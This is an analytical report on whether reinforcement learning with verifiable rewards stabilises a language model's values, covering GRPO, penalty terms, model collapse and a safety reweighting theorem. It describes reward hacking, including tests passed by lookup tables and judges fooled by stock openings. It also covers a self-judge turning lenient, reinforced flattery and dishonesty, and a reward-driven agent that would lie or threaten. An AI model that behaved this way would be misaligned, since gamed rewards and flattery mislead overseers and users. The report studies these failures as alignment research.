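# Do verifiable rewards anchor an AI model's values, or only the capabilities that can be checked?

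## What a verifiable reward is and what it would mean to anchor values

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human writing. A much smaller phase, post-training, then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. Post-training used to rely heavily on people, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate and ranked its own answers by preference. Since late 2024, developers have devoted a growing share of post-training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program computes the reward by checking whether an answer is correct. Researchers disagree about how RLVR affects behaviour that no program checks.

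### Learning from one's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns largely from its own answers. It generates several answers to a prompt, each one is scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Models also learn from model output outside reinforcement learning. For example, to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct worked answers from a half-trained version of the model and used them as examples for the next round of training, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). It added about 200,000 samples on other subjects, some of them written by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The reward for helpfulness also came from a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 four times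 which of two answers was better, averaging the results, and training a reward model (a network that predicts such scores) on the 66,000 pairs with a clear preference.

The worry about values starts from pipelines like this one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that human annotators corrected some of R1's early training examples, but in much of the rest of the process, models grade models. Suppose the judge model slightly favors flattering answers. A model trained on its verdicts will flatter a little more, and if that model then judges its successor or writes the successor's training examples, the bias passes on and may grow. The graders are unlikely to catch the bias because they share it. Checking against facts will eventually expose an arithmetic error, but there is no equally obvious check for a slow change in what passes for an honest or considerate answer.

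The usual reply is that some graders, such as unit tests, proof checkers and answer keys, are not models. Their standard for accepting an answer does not change when the model's tendencies do, so training that relies on them stays tied to something outside the model.

### What the checkers check

A checker, which research papers usually call a verifier, is a program that decides whether an answer passes. The simplest kind compares the answer with a key. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model adds the primes and puts its result in a marked box. A short pattern-matching routine then extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if the number is 77, regardless of how the model reached it.

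Unit tests suit tasks with many right answers. Lambert's example is a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The checker runs the model's code and tests whether it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is commonly 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails, though some developers make it proportional to the number passed. Any program that gets those three inputs right earns the full reward, including one that just looks up the three values in a table.

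Proof checkers are stricter. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It rejects a proof with any gap, so it checks the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The formal statement may still fail to capture the question someone meant to ask.

Developers use the term more broadly than these cases suggest. Some checkers test whether an answer follows an instruction, such as having exactly three paragraphs. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe grades science questions by fuzzy string matching, which accepts an answer that is close enough to the reference text. A required paragraph count is an outside standard in the sense that the model's arguments cannot change it, but it is a rule someone wrote rather than a truth about the world.

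### The objective and its penalty

The name RLVR comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the existing objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback and put a checking function where the reward model had been. In slightly tidied notation, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

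Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is an answer sampled from the model π_θ, and r is the checker's score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert and colleagues used 10 for a pass. The second term penalizes π_θ for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

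The penalty is there because training on a narrow task can make a model worse in other ways. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all their evaluations typically fell, although in one set of runs it rose.

This penalty may not be enough to protect a model's values. The formula averages over the training prompts, so if those are mathematics problems, the penalty directly penalizes changes in how the model answers mathematics problems, but not changes in how it answers a request for medical advice. It may penalize the latter indirectly, since the same parameters produce both answers. The penalty also keeps the model close to the reference model even when the reference model behaves badly, for example by flattering users.

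In practice, the pull toward the reference model is often weak or missing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a penalty weight β of 0.001 and describes replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, in the 10,400-step run of the experimental model R1-Zero. Updating the reference this way limits how fast the model changes more than how far it can eventually move from its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

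### One step of GRPO

The common method for maximising the objective is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second large network to predict how well the model should do on a given prompt. GRPO doesn't need this network because it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the average. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a learned reward model, and *DeepSeek-R1* later used GRPO with rule-based checkers.

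Suppose a model answers one mathematics problem 8 times. 3 answers match the answer key and score 1, and the other 5 score 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, so each matching answer gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each of the others gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives this plain form before adding a normalising step. *DeepSeekMath* divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.484, which turns the two figures into roughly +1.29 and −0.77. The division changes the size of the push but not its direction.

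Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the 3 passing answers and lowers the probability of those in the 5 failing ones, within a limit. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the typical limit as about 20 per cent. For example, if a token in a passing answer had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it, raising that probability above 0.12 no longer improves the objective. The slightly changed model then samples answers to the next batch of problems, and the cycle repeats.

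If all 8 answers pass, or all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the checker's verdicts have no effect on the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* filters such groups out. More important for values, the checker checks only the final answer, but the push applies to the whole text, so it also reinforces anything else that tends to accompany a pass. Suppose 3 of the 8 answers pass, and the model sometimes closes with a very confident sentence. If all 8 answers have one, the pushes cancel, because 3 × 0.625 and 5 × 0.375 both come to 1.875. If all 3 passing answers have one but only 2 of the failures do, the confident sentence gets a net push of 1.875 − 0.75 = +1.125, even though nothing checked whether the confidence was warranted. This is simplified (real updates depend on the exact tokens and on what came before them), but it fits Lambert's remark that the algorithm makes "behaviors that are correlated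 with correct answers" more likely.

### Where RLVR sits in a real pipeline

No widely used assistant is trained with RLVR alone, and most of the explicit teaching about conduct happens in the other stages. To train Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, on about 939,000 prompts. About 111,000 of these concerned safety or requests that the model should decline. Next came preference tuning, which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. RLVR came last and used only about 30,000 prompts, with checkers that graded school and competition mathematics and compliance with precise instructions.

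DeepSeek gave the checkers a much larger role. R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its answers were hard to read and it was fairly weak at writing and open-ended questions. To address these weaknesses, DeepSeek trained the released R1 with checkers between rounds of supervised fine-tuning, then added a last stage that mixed checkers with learned reward models. A learned model, rather than a checker, graded safety in that stage. It was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, where a model earns the reward by a route its designers did not intend.

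Training recipes from 2026 still combine RLVR with other methods. In *Rufus-Air*, published in September, RLVR follows supervised fine-tuning and is the first of several reinforcement-learning stages. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), one fine-tuned model is developed into separate specialists in mathematics, code, tool use, human preference and other areas, which are then distilled into a single general model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that pipelines using only reinforcement learning learn less from a teacher model and depend more on the checker. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that the developers of the leading commercial systems have not released full details, so the proportions they use are unknown.

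Finished models are therefore poor evidence of RLVR's effects. If a model that went through RLVR behaves well, the cause may be the safety examples in its fine-tuning set or a reward model applied afterwards. To isolate the effect of RLVR, one has to compare the model just before that stage with the model just after it.

### Values, capability and spillover

A capability is something a model can do when prompted, such as solving an equation or writing a persuasive email. In this report, a model's values are its stable tendencies in matters such as honesty, harm and whose interests count, including when its behavior isn't graded. This definition applies whether or not a model has wants or beliefs. Being able to write a convincing phishing email is a capability, while writing one for anyone who asks reflects values. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a behavior reflects capabilities or values.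 A model that gives a false answer may not know the correct one, or it may know it and say something else, and a test that counts only false answers can't distinguish the two cases.

Spillover is a change in ungraded behaviour caused by training on graded behaviour. Language mixing in R1-Zero is probably a harmless example. The model's accuracy reward did not depend on the language of its reasoning, and it began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's multilingual training, so the reward may only have allowed an existing tendency to appear. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Spillover is more serious when the ungraded behaviour is honesty or the handling of dangerous requests.

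### Anchoring and non-disturbance

People who say that verifiable rewards "anchor" a model may mean that the rewards pull back values that have shifted, or only that training on checkable tasks leaves values unchanged. The first, correction, is anchoring in the full sense. The second, non-disturbance, is a weaker claim and needs different evidence.

Suppose a model answers honestly on 90 of 100 test questions, and later training, perhaps on a flattering judge's verdicts, lowers that to 70. The model is then trained on mathematics with an answer key. Its honesty should climb back toward 90 if verifiable rewards anchor values, but stay near 70 if they merely leave values undisturbed. If the experiment starts with the undamaged model instead, a score of 90 before and after the mathematics training fits either account, because there was nothing to correct. That experiment is easier to run, and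 people often offer its result as evidence of anchoring.

A rise would not settle the question by itself either, because training might make a model more cautious in general. That would look like correction in a model that had become reckless and like new damage in one that already refused too much. Anchoring would bring both models back toward the same values.

Preventing drift over generations requires the stronger property. If each generation picks up a small bias from model-written data and model-made judgments, a training stage that disturbs nothing passes that bias on unchanged. Non-disturbance is still useful because it would let developers add a great deal of RLVR without undoing their other work.

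The *Tülu 3* results show the difference on a small scale, because Lambert and colleagues published scores for each training stage. The figures below are average scores on six safety tests for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and higher scores are better.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
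| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Preference tuning lowered the safety score at every model size, so the RLVR stage had a loss it could reverse. During RLVR, the scores fell slightly further at 8B and 70B, but the 405B model regained 1.2 of the 2.2 points it had lost. The results for the two smaller models are roughly consistent with RLVR leaving values undisturbed, perhaps with slight erosion, and the 405B result is at least compatible with mild correction.

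I would not put much weight on any of it.

The changes are a point or two, each from a single training run, and the 70B run barely moved the model. The penalty also used the preference-tuned model as its reference, so the objective held each model near the lowered score rather than the original one. A proper test would deliberately shift a model's values by a known amount and then train it against the checkers.

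There are three views on what such tests should find. The first is that training for correct answers makes a model's values more stable, because the habit of meeting an outside standard carries over to behaviour that nobody grades. The second is that this training doesn't affect values, because the checkers test only skills. The third is that it changes values in ways nobody chose, because the same parameters produce both graded and ungraded behaviour.

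## The case that checkable answers keep training tied to the truth

Three arguments support the view that correctness training makes a model's values more stable. The first is that a checker stops a model from approving its own mistakes. The second is that flattery doesn't work on a program, so the model gets no reward for it. The third, and most ambitious, is that a system trained to track the truth will also acquire good values.

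### How a model comes to approve its own mistakes

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and its developers want to train it further on the answers that it judges to be right. It accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 of the 60 right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 74 training examples, or 73 per cent, are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones would keep 60 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so about 97 per cent of the examples would be right.

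But a mediocre judge is still useful as long as it doesn't get worse, because 73 per cent is better than 60. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, here 90/50, or 1.8. If the next model were right 73 per cent of the time and the judge stayed the same, another round would give a training set that was 83 per cent right.

But this judge is the model being trained, and it may become less accurate. If it drifts until it accepts 95 per cent of all answers, right or wrong, filtering does nothing and the training set is 60 per cent right again. If it starts accepting the mistakes it often makes, and passes 90 per cent of wrong answers but only 60 per cent of right ones, it keeps 36 wrong and 36 right answers out of every 100. Half the training set is then wrong, which is worse than with no filtering.

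*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) observed the drift towards accepting everything. One model both followed instructions and judged, item by item, whether its answers had met them. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent by step 400, even though the reward it gave itself improved. Because the same parameters wrote and judged the answers, training could raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Training can't make a fixed outside judge more lenient, and that judge need not be a program. When Dash and colleagues used a separate language model to judge, IFEval scores rose by up to 11.1 points. The separate judge prevented the drift because training on the answers didn't alter it, and a checker is the clearest case of a judge that training can't alter.

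Other rewards that a model generates for itself tend to fail in a similar way. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a 2025 paper on self-rewarding reinforcement learning, proves that this reward pushes the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. In the experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model but one failed under prolonged training on majority votes or on its own confidence. The exception, a small model specialized in mathematics, stayed stable with voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when its own confidence was the reward.

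The failure can take a while to appear. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers vary and so rarely match a wrong majority. In another, the accuracy of the voted rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Researchers don't yet know when voting can safely replace a checker. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes share a common component, since they should largely cancel out if they don't.

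A small amount of outside checking seems to fix most of this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which adding a Lean proof check to the majority answer brought scores within 0.2 points of training on true answers (35.40 against 35.56 for one model, averaged over nine benchmarks). In another study, providing correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label rather than picking them at random. These results are probably the best evidence for the argument, since developers can rarely check everything.

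### Verification and model collapse

The theory behind this argument grew out of work on model collapse, the loss of performance that can follow when models train on model-generated data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter has to be to prevent it. They considered a classifier that learns from machine-generated labels, of which a fraction p are wrong. A filter keeps a fraction φ of the correctly labelled examples and a fraction ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on whether p lies below or above the breakdown point

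$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

The new classifier agrees with the best possible one in every case when the error rate is below p⋆, and gets every case wrong when the error rate is above it. The switch is abrupt because p⋆ is the error rate at which half of the examples that pass the filter are wrong.

For the self-judge above, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.5, so the breakdown point is about 0.64. The model's error rate of 0.40 is below that, so the theorem doesn't predict collapse. The checker's breakdown point is about 0.95, which leaves a much wider margin. The theorem covers a single round of training with only two possible labels. It also assumes that the filter's decisions are independent across examples, which is false if a model repeatedly approves the same mistake.

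Feng and colleagues also trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, counting an answer as right if it came within 1 per cent of the true values. When the model generated 50 candidates and chose the one it rated most probable, it was right 19.2 per cent of the time, slightly below its 20.2 per cent without search. A checker with access to the true values found a right answer among the 50 in 60.4 per cent of cases, so the model often produced a right answer but failed to pick it out. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that generated them, while filtering with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy.

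Their results on news summaries were less clear-cut. Llama-2 improved when it was trained on the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, but when the stronger Llama-3 selected the summaries, training worked about as well as it did with random selection. An outside judge isn't automatically better, at least when that judge is another model.

Later work looked at many rounds of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a vector of true coefficients. Their verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, which may be somewhat off, and accepts data points that roughly agree with it. If θ̂ᵏ is the estimate after k rounds, and e_k is its average squared distance from θ_c, they show that

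$$e_k \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\, e_0 + \text{noise}, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

and that the noise vanishes as the amount of verified data per round grows without limit. The estimate therefore moves towards whatever the verifier believes. If the verifier is right, the estimate converges on the truth. If it is slightly wrong, the estimate may improve at first, then level off or get worse. A stricter verifier speeds up the process without changing where it ends.

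*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier with exact access to the true values. When the verifier accepts only answers whose errors are small compared with the randomness in the generated answers, each round of training shrinks the starting error by a roughly constant factor. Stricter checking isn't always better, because it leaves less data to train on and, when the answers vary little, mostly selects cases the model already handles well. If training updates only some of the parameters, errors in the frozen ones remain and can limit how far the rest improve.

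These results support the argument well for checked answers. Extending them to values is harder, because an answer key for mathematics contains no information about honesty or harm. In the analysis by Yi and colleagues, only the verifier's information pulls the estimate in any particular direction. Without a verifier, each round reproduces the previous estimate with added noise. If values behave like directions the verifier has no information about, a mathematics checker would neither restore them nor stop them from drifting. However, this is an analogy from linear regression to language models, and values may not be separable from skills in this way.

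### A grader that nobody can please

People who rank answers may prefer the ones that agree with them, and a reward model trained on their rankings then rewards the assistant for agreeing. This incentive can arise even if errors don't build up. Verma says preference tuning teaches "taste" by scoring answers with a learned judge, while RLVR teaches "judgment" by scoring them with a program.

Learned judges can be easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe language models that accepted a single colon as an answer, and a training run in which 94 per cent of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge gave that opening high scores. An answer key doesn't have this weakness. If the correct answer is 77, a response of 77 earns the reward whether or not it also compliments the user.

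*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Taken literally, that is too strong, since models find ways to pass unit tests without solving the task. But gaming a test doesn't involve pleasing anyone, so the narrower claim about flattery can still hold.

It is quite narrow, though. A flattering sentence can still become more likely if it happens to accompany right answers, as the confident closing sentence did in the GRPO example. A checker also removes the reward for flattery only from the stage it grades. A pipeline that ends with a learned reward for helpfulness, as DeepSeek-R1's did, may reward flattery again.

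*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues more broadly for rewards that come from the world. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience and less from human examples and ratings. If a person scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn to prefer a plan that is better than the person realises. A grounded reward instead measures what happened, such as whether a user's sleep improved. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by learning from a formal proof system (TechRepublic, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

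This is mainly an argument about capability. It explains how an agent could surpass its human raters, and it supports anchoring only to the extent that the measurements capture what people care about. Silver and Sutton do let users shape the reward. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, a learned function turns it into a reward based on measurements, and the user's feedback adjusts that function over time. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a critical blog essay, agrees that agents need signals from real results, but objects that an account centred on reinforcement learning neglects how much people learn from one another through language. Giving the user the final say also creates a problem for the incentive argument, because an agent might learn that cheerful reports satisfy the user as well as real progress does.

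The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). He expects an agent whose motives came almost entirely from such rewards to be "sociopathic", treating people well only when that increased its reward. In the discussion under his post, he adds that it makes little difference whether the agent reasons explicitly about its reward or comes to regard callous behaviour as normal. On this view, even if the outcome is measured accurately and flattery cannot change the measurement, training may still produce an agent that flatters, lies or threatens whenever doing so helps it reach that outcome.

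Byrnes limits this objection to systems in which reinforcement learning supplies nearly all the motivation. He thinks most of current language models' tendencies come from pretraining on human text, with reinforcement learning adding comparatively little. He expected developers to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fairly easily, reasoning that if a model can learn that right answers are good, it can learn from similar feedback that flagrant lying is bad. His prediction concerns lies a grader can detect, and it requires someone to grade the lying, since rewarding right answers would not be enough to correct it.

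### From tracking the truth to good values

The most ambitious argument has a strong form and a modest one, which is about habits. Rewarding a model for correct answers encourages it to double-check its work and abandon reasoning that fails. R1-Zero, for example, began to stop partway through solutions and re-examine earlier steps. If that habit is general, the model might also correct itself when it is about to mislead someone.

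The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar link in people. In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), she treats intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness as a kind of moral virtue. But on her account a virtue requires a characteristic motivation as well as reliable success, and a checker tests only for success. Self-correction also requires a standard to correct towards. A mathematics problem supplies one, but in matters of conduct the model would have to use whatever standard it already has. Careful review could therefore make a phishing email more convincing, just as it could make an honest report more accurate.

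Elon Musk has made a version of the stronger claim, that truth-seeking itself makes an AI safe. In April 2023, shortly before he announced his company xAI, he told Fox News that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe. He said such a system would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. This assumes that training can make a system curious, that a curious system will find people interesting, and that it will treat well whatever interests it. The last assumption looks weakest, since biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. The first is also doubtful for RLVR, because a checker rewards correct answers to the questions developers set, whether or not the model wants to know anything else.

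Moral realism offers a deeper reason to connect truth with goodness. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. To get from there to anchored values, one needs roughly four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A good enough reasoner can discover them.
3. A reasoner that recognises a moral truth will be motivated to act on it.
4. Training on checkable problems develops the kind of reasoning that discovers moral truths.

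Peter Singer gives some support to the idea that reasoning has moral consequences. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Once people have to justify their conduct to others in impartial terms, consistency pushes them to count outsiders' interests too.

The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. It could excel at mathematics, and at understanding people where that helped it get more computers, without caring about anyone. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system might be extremely capable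 in this sense without being fully rational, so the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that a fully rational being would act on.

A moral realist has two replies. The first is that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, while what matters here is which minds a given kind of training tends to produce. Brilliant minds that are indifferent to morality might be possible but rare. The second reply disputes Bostrom's definition of intelligence. In a 2022 *Ratio* paper on existential risk and orthogonality, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a generally intelligent system should be able to reflect on its goals as well as pursue them. A system that could reason about everything except whether its goal was worth having would be oddly limited.

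Byrnes thinks that good moral reasoning combines observation and logic with social and moral instincts, and that every "ought" comes from the instincts. On this view, an AI that reasoned superbly but lacked those instincts would have nothing to start from. A commenter on his post replies that if moral realism is true, the starting instincts don't matter, and developers should care instead about whether the AI can "eventually find and be motivated by objective moral truths". The commenter doesn't claim that realism is true, but worries about staking the future on any single theory of ethics. That worry applies equally to relying on realism and to relying on instincts.

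The orthogonality thesis shows that good values don't follow from capability alone, so anyone who relies on premise 3 has to defend it separately. It doesn't refute the realist's argument, because a possible exception isn't evidence about what usually happens. Premise 4 is a problem even for a convinced realist. Ethics has no answer key like the ones for arithmetic, so mathematics training would have to improve moral reasoning indirectly. Language models can already explain why deception is wrong, because they were trained on a lot of text about it, but an argument about discovering moral truths can't settle whether they will avoid deceiving people.

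### Which kind of anchoring each argument would establish

The model in the earlier example fell from 90 to 70 out of 100 on honesty after training on a flattering judge's verdicts. If the argument about self-approved errors succeeds, a checker corrects the model's mathematics and keeps more such errors from building up. The model's honesty would stay at 70 unless the mathematics training had side effects, which the argument does not rule out. The argument therefore shows that a checker corrects the answers it can check, but for values it shows at most that a checker removes one source of drift.

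If the incentive argument is right, honesty would also stay at about 70. Once flattery is no longer rewarded, training stops encouraging more of it but doesn't penalise the flattery the model has already learned. The argument is therefore a reason to expect training to leave honesty as it was, and it covers only the pressure to please a grader.

A habit of self-correction could make a model more honest if the model still treats honesty as its standard and falls short through carelessness. If the flattering judge also changed that standard, the same habit would make the new values more consistent and therefore harder to change.

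Only the discovery of moral truths would fully correct the model, restoring its honesty whatever its starting point. Even then, the model would move towards what is morally true, which may differ from the values its developers gave it.

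## Why a checker might leave values alone, and why it might move them

Mathematics training can change a model's values only through side effects. There should be hardly any of these on the non-disturbance view, because a passing answer earns the same reward whatever values it expresses. They are normal on the spillover view, because the same parameters produce every answer. Both views have some mathematical support.

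### Equal rewards for answers that pass

Suppose a model has to calculate how much interest a lender collects on £200 at 30 per cent a month over two months, without compounding. The right answer is £120. In one response, the model gives that figure and warns that such loans trap people in debt. In another, it gives the same figure and congratulates the lender on a good business. The checker extracts 120 from both and scores both 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage and the reward favours neither attitude.

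Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the RLVR objective on a given prompt is the total probability of a passing answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 whether the model always gives the same passing answer or divides its probability among several in any proportion. A model that always warns about debt and one that always congratulates the lender are therefore equally good solutions, provided their answers pass.

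But training can still favour one of them. GRPO learns from a sample of the model's answers, and common answers turn up in the sample more often. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct and contain the warning, and a tenth are correct and contain the congratulations. A group of 8 then has on average 4 warnings and 0.8 congratulations. Each passing answer gets the same advantage, so the warnings together get five times the push. For two passing answers a and b, Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in one step is

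$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} K\, \big(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage that all passing answers share, and K is the number of samples. The change is positive whenever a is more common than b, so on average the gap keeps widening. Rare answers may disappear altogether. If an answer has a probability of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups of 8 will contain it, and training can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples.

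Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with three correct outputs. Even when the three were equally likely at first, chance differences in sampling grew until one dominated. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this sampling noise to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a population by luck. The noise shrinks with the square root of the group size, so four times as many samples per prompt would halve it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that, in a trained language model, GRPO tended to raise the probability of correct solutions that were already likely and almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones.

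These studies looked at different ways of solving a problem, and attitudes may behave differently. If the result carries over to attitudes, training without a penalty would strengthen whatever attitude already accompanies most passing answers. For example, a model that usually flatters would flatter more.

### The reweighting theorem

The penalty removes this tendency, at least in theory. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives the model that would result if training fully maximised the penalised objective. It assumes that the model first picks one of a finite number of response patterns, such as setting up an equation or trying out numbers, and then writes an answer following it. On a given prompt, each pattern r has a fixed success rate g(r), the share of its answers that pass the checker, and a fixed safe rate s(r), the share that are harmless.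 Training changes only how often the model uses each pattern.

Let p(r) be the probability of pattern r in the reference model and q(r) its probability after training. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_r q(r)\,g(r) \;-\; \beta \sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

The probabilities q(r) must add up to 1, so the standard method adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each q(r) to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the same steps for a general reward. They give

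$$g(r) - \beta\left(\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for q(r) gives the optimum:

$$q^\star(r) = \frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = \exp\!\big(g(r)/\beta\big)$$

E[w] is the average weight under the reference model, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each pattern's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its success rate. Two patterns with the same success rate keep their old ratio, so if the debt warnings and the congratulations accompany right answers equally often, training doesn't change their relative frequency. The equal-reward argument supports this conclusion only when training includes the penalty.

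The new overall safe rate is the average of s(r) under the new probabilities, which is E[s·w]/E[w]. Since E[s·w] equals E[s]·E[w] plus the covariance of s and w, the change in the safe rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^\star}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and E[w] both taken under the reference model. Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof establishes equality. If safety and success are statistically independent across patterns, the covariance is zero and the safe rate stays where it was. (Their experiments, on models trained for mathematics and code, also found little change in harmfulness.)

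For example, take two patterns that the reference model uses equally often, with β at 0.2:

| Pattern | Share before | Success rate | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | e⁴ ≈ 54.6 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.6 | e³ ≈ 20.1 | 0.269 |

If 90 per cent of A's answers and 70 per cent of B's are safe, the overall safe rate starts at 0.80. After training it is 0.731 × 0.9 + 0.269 × 0.7, or 0.846. The covariance formula gives the same increase of 0.046, which is the covariance (about 1.73) divided by the average weight (about 37.3).

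If we exchange the two safe rates, so that the more successful pattern is the less safe one, the overall safe rate falls from 0.80 to 0.754. The success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.746 in both cases, so developers who watched only the training score could not tell the two cases apart. The same checker can make a model safer or less safe, depending on whether the patterns that were more successful before training also happened to be safer.

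### How much rests on independence

The value of β doesn't affect the safe rate if safety and success are exactly independent, but it can matter a great deal if they are only roughly independent. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-R1's penalty weight was also 0.001. At 0.001, a pattern that passes just one percentage point more often than another gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. The optimum then puts almost all the probability on the most successful pattern, so the model's safe rate becomes that pattern's safe rate, which would be 0.90 or 0.70 in the example.

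Real training runs probably stop well short of that optimum. Cho and colleagues stopped theirs early, following an existing recipe. So if a model is about as safe after RLVR as before, that may be because training didn't move it very far, and the theorem may have little to do with it.

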